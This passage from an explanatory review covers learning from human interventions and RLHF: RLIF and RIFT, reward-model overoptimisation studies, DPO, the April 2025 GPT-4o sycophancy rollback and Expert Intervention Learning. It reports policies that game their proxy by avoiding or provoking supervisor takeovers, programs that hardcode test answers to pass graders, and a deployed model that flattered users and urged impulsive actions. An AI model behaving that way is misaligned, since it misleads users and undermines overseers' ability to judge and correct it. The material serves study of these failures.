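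The comparison is somewhat uneven, however. In the ordinary DAgger runs, the supervisor intervened when the learner's action differed from their own by more than a threshold, while RLIF's supervisor consulted a value function, which contains far more information about the task. When interventions were timed at random for both methods, RLIF averaged 35 on the pen task and human-gated DAgger averaged 38, and both averaged 67 on the walker. RLIF kept a clear lead only on the hopper, 91 to 51.

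RLIF can probably learn from random takeovers because of its starting data. Luo and colleagues gave the hopper learner 50 expert demonstrations in which every step had a reward of 0. Those steps never receive a penalty, so even randomly placed penalties make the expert's behaviour look better than the learner's. The results with random timing also varied widely between runs, with a spread of 50 points for the middling walker supervisor.

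Another test directly varied the quality of the supervisor's judgement. The walker supervisor with a score of 20 produced a policy that scored 103 when the supervisor's value function came from the best data. The policy's score fell to 67 when the value function came from a mediocre expert's data, and to 34 when it came from a very poor expert's. RLIF can therefore overcome a supervisor's lack of driving skill, but it has no similar protection against poor judgement.

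Luo and colleagues then had a person supervise a real robot arm and take over by touching a 3D mouse. The arm had to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, using only camera images and its own sensors. Training started from five imperfect demonstrations. After six rounds, or about 20 minutes, the arm succeeded in all 20 trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth in seven rounds, succeeding in 19 of 20 trials. With so few trials, the perfect score on the peg is compatible with a true success rate of about 86%. Even so, the results show that one person timed interventions well enough for the arm to learn two short tasks, in which each attempt lasted at most five seconds.

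RLIF was less reliable in another study. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method, which estimates the whole spread of possible returns instead of only the average. In simulated robot tasks where people decided when to intervene, the new method succeeded 94% of the time at arranging boxes, far more often than RLIF. RLIF also did poorly when a real robot had to insert a USB plug. Zhang and colleagues think the likely cause was late or inaccurate interventions, since the operator's view was partly blocked and the task required great precision. Their setup gave a reward of +10 for success in addition to the −1 before each intervention, so the training was not reward-free.

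### All the ways to be left alone

A policy can avoid interventions and still fail at its task, as Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) show in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* with a simulated lunar lander. Their supervisor stops the craft if it descends too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, so the supervisor had no reason to intervene, but the craft never landed.

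To explain this, Pronovost and colleagues describe each policy by how much time it spends on each pair of state s and action a:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · [P₀(s, a) + γP₁(s, a) + γ²P₂(s, a) + …]

where Pₜ(s, a) is the probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t. The factor 1 − γ makes all the values of d add up to 1. This list of shares is the policy's occupancy measure. If policies may choose actions at random, the occupancy measures of all possible policies form a polytope, a flat-sided shape like a cube or a pyramid but usually with many more dimensions.

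Let φ(s, a) be the probability that the person intervenes when the policy takes action a in state s. The policy's intervention rate is the sum of d(s, a) · φ(s, a) over all states and actions. This sum is linear in d, so the policies with the lowest possible intervention rate form a face of the polytope, which may be a single corner, an edge or a whole side.

If the supervisor interrupts every action that differs from the best one, the face is a single point and avoiding interventions solves the task. If they interrupt only one bad action in one state, nearly every policy that avoids it lies on the face, including many that achieve nothing.

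Pronovost and colleagues define how informative a supervisor's interventions are by the largest difference in intended reward between any two policies on this face. When the difference is small, the interventions are highly informative, because it hardly matters which remaining policy the learner ends up with. If the difference is at most 2 points, for example, every policy on the face is within 2 points of the best one.

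However, the best policy on the face may not be the best policy overall. If a nervous supervisor grabs the wheel whenever the car moves, only a parked car avoids interventions. The difference is then zero, so these interventions count as perfectly informative. The definition works as intended only when the supervisor does not interrupt good behaviour.

### Landing, hovering and crashing

In a simplified version of the lander, the craft makes one decision, whether to land, hover or crash, and the supervisor intervenes only on a crash. The polytope is a triangle with one corner for each action, and the face without interventions is the edge between landing and hovering. If landing is worth 1 and hovering 0, the intended reward differs by 1 between the ends of this edge. If the supervisor also intervened on hovering, only the landing corner would be free of interventions, and the difference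 would be 0.

The learner has to pick some point on the edge, and the supervisor's interventions cannot determine which. The algorithm that RLIF uses includes a bonus for entropy, which is a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. It maximises minus the intervention rate plus ω times the entropy, where ω sets the size of the bonus. The solution gives each action a probability proportional to

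exp(−φ(a) / ω)

When ω is small, the craft almost never crashes. It lands half the time and hovers half the time.

Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), the method of Pronovost and colleagues, replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty for moving away from the prior policy, the one that existed before anyone intervened. The penalty is ω times the KL divergence, which is the average of log[π(a)/π₀(a)] over the new policy's choices, where π is the new policy and π₀ the prior one. The solution becomes proportional to

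π₀(a) · exp(−φ(a) / ω)

Suppose the prior policy lands 60% of the time, hovers 10% and crashes 30%. With ω close to zero, RIFT removes the crashes and scales up the other two probabilities, so the probability of landing is 0.6/0.7, or about 86%.

| Policy | Land | Hover | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-regularised learner | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| First prior policy | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| RIFT from the first prior | 86% | 14% | 0% |
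| Second prior policy | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| RIFT from the second prior | 14% | 86% | 0% |

The second prior swaps the probabilities of landing and hovering, and RIFT then hovers about 86% of the time. The supervisor behaves the same way with both priors. The interventions remove crashing, but the ratio of landing to hovering comes entirely from the prior policy.

The crash rate also depends on ω. At ω = 0.5, RIFT from the first prior still crashes about 5.5% of the time. As ω grows without limit, RIFT returns to the prior policy and its 30% crash rate, while the entropy-regularised learner approaches an equal three-way split and crashes 33% of the time, which is worse than the policy it was meant to improve. Pronovost and colleagues prove that RIFT's exact solution never has a higher intervention rate than the prior policy, and has a lower one whenever improvement is possible.

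In a task with many steps, an action can be harmless in itself but make a later intervention unavoidable. If some policy avoids interventions completely, both methods eliminate such actions as ω approaches zero. The entropy-regularised learner then chooses among the remaining actions with no task reward. RIFT in effect chooses among them with a reward of log π₀(a | s), where π₀(a | s) is the prior policy's probability of taking action a in state s. In the one-decision example, this reward is −0.51 for landing and −2.30 for hovering under the first prior. If the prior policy has bad habits that the supervisor never interrupts, the same formula rewards those habits.

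No rule for choosing from the face can avoid this problem in general. Pronovost and colleagues show that if the face contains at least two different occupancy measures, any fixed choice is wrong for some intended reward. To prove this, they take a state and action that the chosen policy and another policy on the face use to different extents, and define a reward that favours the other policy's usage. RIFT therefore assumes that the prior policy already leans towards what the person wants.

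### How well RIFT worked

Pronovost and colleagues tested this idea with simulated supervisors who could only stop the system, never demonstrate a correction. They first trained the policy to imitate demonstrations, then gave it a reward of −1 at each stop. In most tests, the supervisor used a fully trained expert's value function to compare the policy's action with the best action, and stopped the run if the difference in value exceeded a threshold. A low threshold produces frequent, informative stops, but many poor actions pass when the threshold is high.

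RIFT did better than RLIF in the lunar lander, a two-legged walker and a simulated running robot called Half Cheetah. The gap was widest when the threshold was high and the prior policy was good, as expected from the one-decision example. With informative stops, RLIF also did well. In Half Cheetah, the robot trained with RLIF bounced up and down and crept forwards, while the one trained with RIFT ran faster.

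RLIF also had less information to learn from here than in Luo and colleagues' experiments, where the training data included the supervisor's corrections and some demonstrations. The comparison is therefore a fair test of learning from stops alone, but it doesn't contradict RLIF's success with the robot arm.

RLIF performed much worse in the lunar lander when stops came late. Pronovost and colleagues delayed each stop by a fixed number of steps, so the penalty fell on an action that had little to do with the mistake.

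| Delay in steps | RLIF success | RIFT success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 8 | 27% | 100% |
| 20 | 35% | 99% |
| 32 | 1% | 99% |
| 64 | 2% | 99% |

RLIF's figures are uncertain by up to about 27 percentage points, so its partial recovery at 20 steps may be noise. Its collapse at longer delays is much clearer.

RIFT still landed on 95% of runs when the supervisor randomly missed 99% of the steps that called for a stop. Misses weaken the average penalty, but training ran for 2.5 million steps, which left plenty of stops to learn from. Random unwarranted stops did more damage because they cut the run short, so the policy never experienced what would have come next. RIFT's success fell to 85% when a good landing had a 95% chance of being stopped, and to 61% when the chance was 99%.

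Further tests used simple physical rules, such as a limit on the speed of descent near the ground. RIFT landed the craft, while RLIF kept it at a distance. But when the rule covered only horizontal motion, and so did nothing to prevent crashes, some RIFT policies crashed into the ground. When Pronovost and colleagues made the rule on vertical speed so strict that it prohibited some of the expert's behaviour, RIFT landed in ways that neither the expert nor the prior policy had shown. The craft came down very slowly and sometimes circled back for a second attempt.

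In the most revealing test, Pronovost and colleagues removed the useful information from the prior policy by training it on the intervention reward alone. This prior landed successfully in nearly half of its runs, and RIFT left that success rate almost unchanged, because a policy trained only to avoid interventions contains no information beyond the interventions themselves. RIFT's near-perfect scores elsewhere therefore depended on demonstrations as much as on the supervisor.

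In another test, Pronovost and colleagues set the penalty for a stop to zero. The policy still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed. The algorithm had treated a stop as the true end of the task, which unintentionally penalized the policy by removing everything it could have earned afterwards. They fixed this by having the algorithm estimate what the policy would have earned if the run had continued.

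None of these experiments involved a person. Supervising 2.5 million steps would take a person about 69 hours at ten steps per second, the rate of Luo and colleagues' robot. The tests support the theory about which policies remain after interventions, but they don't establish that RIFT would be practical with human supervision.

### Rewarding the person's help

Penalising takeovers can produce a policy that avoids them by making no progress on the task. The early scheme of Peng and colleagues had the opposite fault. It gave a reward of +1 for each step under human control, so the policy gained by misbehaving to make the person take over.

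Suppose the car swerves, and the person takes over ten steps later and drives for 50 steps, each earning a reward of 1. With a discount of 0.99, the swerve leads to a return of about 36. Driving perfectly leads to a return of 0, because the person never touches the wheel. Temporal-difference learning carries the reward back from the person's steps to the swerve, as it should when a reward measures something worth having. The policy can raise its return to nearly 100 by misbehaving whenever it regains control. Peng and colleagues report this from a preliminary experiment and give no success rates, but any algorithm that maximises this reward well enough would have the same incentive.

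The overridden action could not receive a matching reward of −1 because the car never carried it out. RLIF avoids this problem by penalising the step before the takeover, which the car did carry out. The labels in Proxy Value Propagation are values instead of rewards, so they cannot add up over a long takeover.

Rewarding human control can still be useful if the reward cannot spread. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, add a bonus b to steps under human control in order to steer exploration towards the person's corrections. They train two estimates of value. One estimate, Q_task, uses only a reward for completing the task. The policy learns from the other estimate, whose target for each step is

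r + b + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

where b is zero unless the person was in control at that step, r is the task reward and a′ is the policy's action in the next state s′. The bonus raises the value of the corrective action itself, but the value of everything that follows comes from the task reward alone. In the example above, the swerve would gain nothing from the 50 steps of human driving. Teegavarapu and colleagues found this separation critical for stable training. The method does need a task reward, however, so it offers no remedy when nobody can write one.

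### Silence as evidence of approval

The number of takeovers is a proxy for the intended objective, whether training pushes that number up or down, because it depends on the supervisor as well as the driving. An algorithm that optimises it strongly will favour behaviour that changes the number without serving the objective, much as a policy can over-optimise a learned reward model. This can happen without any intent to deceive. The lunar lander, for example, stayed away from the ground only because nothing in its reward favoured landing.

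Peng and colleagues state the assumption behind many of these methods, which is that behaviour matches the person's preferences if the person doesn't intervene. The reliability of this inference depends on what other behaviour the person would have left alone. Suppose one manoeuvre in five is bad, and the supervisor interrupts 60% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. An intervention then raises the probability that a manoeuvre was bad from 20% to 75%, while the absence of one lowers it only to about 9.5%.

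If the supervisor's lapses are independent, the probability falls to about 4% after a second identical manoeuvre without an intervention. But a supervisor who can't see the kerb from their seat will miss the same mistake every time, so more silence provides almost no further evidence.

Even if the supervisor pays perfect attention, the absence of interventions doesn't help choose between landing and hovering. The supervisor in the example allows both, so a lack of intervention is equally likely after either. Even a thousand flights without an intervention would not change the odds between them, which is why RIFT preserves the prior policy's ratio of six to one.

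Real supervisors may be more demanding than this. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to step in when progress stalls, so someone watching a lander hover would probably intervene eventually. If they don't, the missing information has to come from elsewhere, such as a demonstration, a reward for finishing the task or a direct question. A person who watches one flight that lands and another that hovers can immediately say which is better, even if they would have interrupted neither.

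## Learning a reward model from comparisons and optimising it

RLHF usually starts with comparisons like the one between landing and hovering. Most measurements of how well it works come from language models, where the state is a prompt, the action is a whole response, and the person compares two responses to the same prompt.

### From comparisons to a policy

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) describe the usual pipeline in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. It typically starts from a policy that has already learned to imitate example responses.

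1. The policy writes two responses to each prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. A neural network, the reward model, reads a prompt and a response and produces a score. Training adjusts the network until its scores predict the person's choices.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), changes the policy so that its responses score higher.

Step 2 needs a rule that converts scores into choices. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is the formula that Jeon and colleagues apply to pairs of clips, with β set to 1, and it simplifies to

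P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))]

If response A scores 1.5 and response B scores 0.3, exp(−1.2) is about 0.30, so the model predicts that the person picks A 77% of the time. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the choice the person made. It is 0.26 if they picked A and 1.46 if they picked B, so a choice the model predicted badly has more influence on the next adjustment.

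The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.3 would give the same 77%, so a score of 1.5 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

In step 3, the policy maximises the average of

r(x, y) − ω · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy in training and π₀ the policy before this step. Averaged over the policy's responses, the second term is ω times the KL divergence, the same penalty that RIFT uses. If training makes a response ten times as likely, the logarithm is 2.3, and with ω = 0.1 that response has to score at least 0.23 points higher to be worth it. Wolf and colleagues set ω to 0.0001 in their own experiments, where the same change costs only 0.0002 points.

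The penalty is there because the reward model learned from responses that the earlier policy wrote. As the policy changes, it writes responses unlike those, and the scores become less reliable. The best policy for this objective has the same form as RIFT's solution,

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/ω) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the earlier policy was equally likely to write A and B. With ω = 1, the new policy writes A about 3.3 times as often as B. With ω = 0.1, the ratio is about 160,000. A weak penalty therefore makes the policy pick whatever scores highest almost every time, including responses that score highest by mistake.

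### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even unlimited comparisons may not determine a single reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards would produce exactly the same data and so cannot be told apart.

A reward can be altered without changing the results of comparisons between complete drives that all begin at the same spot. One way is to assign every state s a number Φ(s) and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole drive, nearly all these additions cancel, leaving −Φ at the starting point, which is the same for every drive. For example, with γ = 0.99 and Φ equal to 10 beside the kerb and 0 elsewhere, the altered reward gives the car an extra 9.9 points for moving to the kerb, then subtracts 0.1 points for every step it stays there. After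 discounting, those deductions also add up to 9.9.

This ambiguity doesn't harm training in the same environment, because it shifts every drive's return by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged. It could still confuse an engineer who inspects the reward step by step and finds a bonus for approaching the kerb. Comparing short clips, including single steps, removes the ambiguity.

The size of the differences is harder to recover. Suppose a person always prefers a fast arrival to a slow one and a slow arrival to a crash, and never makes a mistake. Returns of 10, 9 and 0 fit these choices, and so do 10, 1 and 0. Suppose also that the car can either arrive slowly for certain or overtake, which leads to a fast arrival half the time and a crash half the time. Overtaking has an average return of 5, which is worse than a slow arrival under the first set of returns and better under the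 second.

The person's mistakes can help distinguish the two sets of returns. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the person would prefer the fast arrival to the slow one 73% of the time with the first set and 99.99% of the time with the second. Skalse and colleagues find that noisy comparisons can therefore determine more about the reward than perfect ones. But this depends on people's mistakes following the assumed formula, and Skalse and colleagues think such assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly.

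The gaps between rewards also matter for language models. The KL-penalised policy sets its probabilities from exp(r/ω), so it depends on how much higher one response scores than another. A policy that always gives the top-scoring response depends only on the order of the responses.

Recordings of a perfect driver leave more about the reward undetermined than nearly all the other sources that Skalse and colleagues studied. They may show only that the options the driver rejected were no better, not how bad they were, though that can be enough to drive well in the same environment. In theory, then, comparisons carry more information about the reward than demonstrations do. But all these results assume unlimited data, and the problems researchers measure in RLHF arise with a limited number of comparisons.

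### Over-optimisation

To find when a rising score stops reflecting improvement on the intended objective, researchers have to measure that objective at many stages of optimisation, which would take a very large number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing the person with a reward model.

Gao and colleagues used a "gold" model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, to label 100,000 pairs of responses. In each pair, they marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score was the intended objective by construction, and they could compute it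 for any response.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the system outputs the one with the highest proxy score, without any further training. The KL divergence from the original policy is then

log n − (n − 1)/n

The other way was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. For each method, Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the gain in gold score, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence:

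- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α measures how fast the gold score rises at first and β how strongly it bends down. Both depend on the proxy and the method. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve looks like this:

| d | KL divergence, in nats | Responses to choose from (n) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
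| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 148 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

(A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.) The peak is at d = 2, where the slope, 1 − 0.5d, is zero. The proxy score of the selected response keeps rising as the number of responses grows, but choosing from 22,000 responses does no better than choosing from six, and the response selected from 24 million is on average no better than one picked at random.

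Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has a known flaw, which is that its slope is infinite at d = 0. It turns down more gradually than the best-of-n formula because a logarithm grows slowly. With the same α and β, it would peak at d ≈ 20, or about 400 nats. Gao and colleagues fitted separate values for the two methods, so these examples don't show which method is better. PPO did use far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation. When they plotted gold score against proxy score rather than KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached a somewhat higher peak.

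Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, where the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with variances of 1 and 0.25. Responses that score 2 points above average on the proxy would then score, on average, 1.6 points above average on the gold score. Optimising the policy against the proxy would therefore always raise the gold score, though by less than it raises the proxy score.

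Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the proxy's training data. Among ordinary responses, for example, longer ones may usually be better, so the proxy learns to reward length. Optimisation then produces responses far longer than any in the data, and at that length, adding more no longer helps. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen policies give very long answers when short ones would have been better.

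In Gao and colleagues' tests, the KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence, so it acted like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at nearly the same KL divergence, although the larger one had less to gain.

A gold model is a convenient stand-in for a person, but a proxy of the same design may resemble the gold model more closely than it would resemble a person. The experiment also leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want, and Gao and colleagues name this omission as the study's main limitation.

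### Larger models, more comparisons and ensembles

In Gao and colleagues' fits, β fell roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's number of parameters, so each further reduction required multiplying the proxy's size. Halving β in the worked example moves the peak from d = 2 to d = 4 and doubles the gain there. Wolf and colleagues also got better gold scores from reward models with 160 million parameters than from ones with 70 million.

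More comparisons also improved Gao and colleagues' proxies, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, whereas training four times on the same comparisons did not raise it. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons.

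Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the intended reward of each response as a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of n draws lies about σ√(2 log n) above the average, so even a perfect judge gains less and less from each extra response. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the policy knows nothing about the quality of the others. If a fraction p of all responses suits a given prompt, the average gain cannot exceed

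σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence. With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and no limit on K, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.3, and a million allow 4.5. A hundred times as much labelling raises the ceiling by little more than a third.

The formula also suggests that K should grow in step with log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats of optimisation. A smaller K leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a larger one risks over-optimisation.

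Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They raised M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy could achieve. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. The √(log M) curve fit clearly better than the log M curve only for the larger proxies. The pattern held when random errors changed a third of the labels, though the fit was looser.

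The evidence therefore supports the slow growth well in this setting, and the exact formula somewhat less well. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses that a fixed policy had already generated. They did not train a policy, use human labels or collect new comparisons during optimisation.

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models. If three models give a padded response 2.0, 1.9 and 0.4, the average is 1.4, while a cautious rule that uses the lowest score gives it 0.4. The cautious rule works when the models make different mistakes. If all three have learned to reward length, their scores might be 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, and the padded response gets a high score whether the rule uses the average or the lowest score.

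*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier work in which ensembles held up better when each member had its own pretraining, the initial training on general text, than when the members shared it and differed only in later fine-tuning. Yet even the members of the more varied ensembles had some failures in common. A preference for long responses is a likely example. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), users tend to prefer longer responses, and reward models can learn that bias. The shared mistake would then come from the labels, so adding more models trained on them would not remove it.

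Wolf and colleagues built ensembles from the reward models of successive training rounds. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging gave no significant improvement over using the latest model alone. Ensembles of the larger models did much better and came close to the best alternative, a single model trained on all the comparisons together.

### Optimising comparisons without a separate reward model

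Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the reward model as a separate network. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it from the best policy for the KL-penalised objective. Taking logarithms of that formula and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = ω · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + ω · log Z(x)

Z(x) is impractical to compute, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. If the person chose A over B, the loss is

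−log σ(ω · log[π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)] − ω · log[π(B|x)/π₀(B|x)])

where σ is now the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), as in Predictive Preference Learning. Everything in this expression comes from the policy in training and the fixed earlier policy, so ordinary supervised learning can minimise it.

To match the 77% preference from the earlier example with ω = 0.1, the policy must make A about 160,000 times as likely relative to B as it was before. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its words, so over 200 words the change comes to only about 6% per word.

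Lambert stresses that DPO still learns a reward, which is contained in the policy's own probabilities. DPO fits that reward to a limited set of comparisons, so there is no obvious reason for over-optimisation to disappear.

The loss also controls only how likely the preferred response is relative to the other. Suppose the preferred response, A, and the rejected response, B, each start at 10%, and training lowers A to 5% and B to 1%. The loss improves even though A has become less likely, and 14 percentage points of probability have moved to responses that nobody compared. Lambert reports that DPO often lowers both probabilities and that researchers don't fully understand the effects. The preference loss of Cai and colleagues has the same weakness, which may help explain why it worked so poorly without cloning.

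*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and similar methods for over-optimisation. These methods have no proxy model to compare with a gold one, so the study measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's responses to those in the dataset. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, which is essentially their best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The evidence therefore supports a rise followed by a fall more strongly than it supports either formula.

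Correcting the training objective for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. The study also found that smaller models, and models allowed less KL divergence, relied more on simple features such as length. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes over-optimisation as persisting across RLHF, DPO and methods that select among finished responses.

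In the table of four combinations, moving from standard RLHF to DPO changes how the optimisation works but does not remove the proxy. DPO learns from a fixed collection of responses, often written by other models. Lambert gives this as a leading explanation for why reinforcement learning tends to do slightly better. Some newer versions of DPO instead collect preferences on responses that the current policy writes during training.

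### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-documented product failure involved GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that proved sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI responded on Sunday 27 April by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

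OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving the model's memory of users and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

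OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback in its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A user may well press thumbs-up for agreement that they would not want from an adviser in the long run. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes, so the thumbs signal is a plausible but unproven contributor.

Several checks failed to stop the release:

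- Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people appeared to like the new version.
- Some expert testers thought that the model felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone and style. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive user results.

The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the training. OpenAI judges these trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users reward agreement, a more agreeable model scores better in both training and the trial. Gao and colleagues could detect over-optimisation because they had a gold score that the policy never trained on, but OpenAI had no comparable measurement for sycophancy.

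After the rollback, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics look good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to offer some versions to volunteers first. It also planned to change its training methods and system prompts to discourage sycophancy directly, and to give long-term satisfaction more weight in user feedback. OpenAI's own accounts of these measures include no results showing how well they worked.

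With GPT-4o, the users' ratings themselves seem to have differed from what users needed, so a reward model that predicted those ratings perfectly would have rewarded agreement just as much. In the experiments with gold models, by contrast, the labels were right by definition and the proxy failed to reproduce them.

### Programmed graders

A learned reward model differs from a programmed grader, which is a fixed rule that checks whether a response meets some condition. Suppose a policy writes computer programs and earns a point for each test they pass. It could earn full marks with a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers, without solving the problem. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking, and Gao and colleagues treat over-optimisation of a reward model as a special case of it.

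The remedies differ, though. The grader is applying its rule correctly, and more comparisons would not change that rule, so an engineer has to rewrite the tests or inspect the programs. If a reward model gives the same program a high score, that score is a wrong prediction of human judgement. When a person reads the program and ranks it below an honest attempt, that comparison becomes a new training example that lowers the score.

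The hovering lander belongs with programmed graders in this respect, because RLIF's penalty for each intervention is a fixed rule.

### New comparisons on the current policy's outputs

The main reply to the evidence on over-optimisation is that developers can replace the reward model during training. They can pause training, have people compare responses from the current policy, fit a new reward model and then resume. If the policy has started to pad its answers, the new comparisons will include padded answers, which people can rank below concise ones.

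DAgger applies the same idea to corrective actions. In both cases, the person gives feedback on the policy's current mistakes, and the new data reduce the distribution shift that occurs with a fixed dataset.

Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of this procedure on a policy with 410 million parameters. In each round, a gold model with 7 billion parameters compared responses to 1,000 prompts in place of the person. After one round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats and fell below that of the starting policy. After four rounds, the score stayed positive even at high KL divergence, however they combined the data.

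Training each reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best, as one would expect from DAgger, which also accumulates data. This version had more data than the others, but the policy also improved substantially when each reward model used only the latest round. The benefit therefore came partly from where the comparisons were collected, not just their number.

The policy's starting point also mattered. The most reliable approach was to return to the original policy in each round and train it against the new reward model. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, it did not recover from earlier over-optimisation, even with a better reward model. Its range of responses had narrowed, and the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

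Most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Each new reward model matched the gold model well on responses like those in its data, but the two diverged again with further optimisation.

Gao and colleagues had predicted the benefit from their reinforcement learning curve. If α and β stay the same in each round and the distances d add up, k rounds add βd · log k to the gold score. This implies that four rounds would raise the highest achievable score fourfold. Wolf and colleagues did not find such a steady gain, but their experiment did not test the formula directly. Their best version restarted the policy each round, and their rounds were long enough to over-optimise, whereas the formula divides a single optimisation run into short stages. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail when the stages became too short.

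Aouad and colleagues derived their ceiling by assuming that the compared pairs are chosen without any knowledge of which responses are good. New comparisons on an optimised policy's outputs break that assumption, because the policy has already learned which responses tend to score well. The ceiling may therefore not apply to repeated labelling. However, choosing pairs more cleverly may not help. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Gleave and Irving (2022) used disagreement within an ensemble to decide what to label next and did no better than with random choice.

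People making repeated comparisons must also be able to recognise the fault, which is harder when a response is persuasive but wrong. A comparison is more limited than a corrective action because the person can only choose between the options offered. If both responses flatter the user equally, either choice leaves the reward for flattery unchanged, while a person who rewrites the response can remove the flattery.

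## Learning a reward or cost from interventions

Some methods use interventions as feedback, as human-gated imitation does, but learn a score from them, as RLHF does. These methods help separate the effect of the kind of feedback from the effect of learning a score. If one of them beats imitation on the same takeovers, the kind of feedback can't be the reason.

### Labelling the steps before a takeover

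Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, introduced Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which they developed further in their 2021 paper. They assume that the person leaves the car alone while it drives well enough and takes over as soon as it doesn't. EIL sorts the steps of each drive into three groups and fits a cost Q(s, a) to them:

- Steps well before a takeover are good enough, so their cost should be at most a threshold B.
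- The last steps before a takeover are bad, so their cost should be above B.
- During a takeover, the person's action should cost less than any other action in the same state.

With B = 0, a bad step with a cost of −0.5 adds 0.5 to the training loss, while one with a cost of 0.3 adds nothing. Outside takeovers, training only has to put each step on the correct side of the threshold. It doesn't have to rank the acceptable actions, which suits a supervisor who doesn't care whether the car is 10 centimetres left or right of the lane's centre. The policy then picks the action with the lowest cost.

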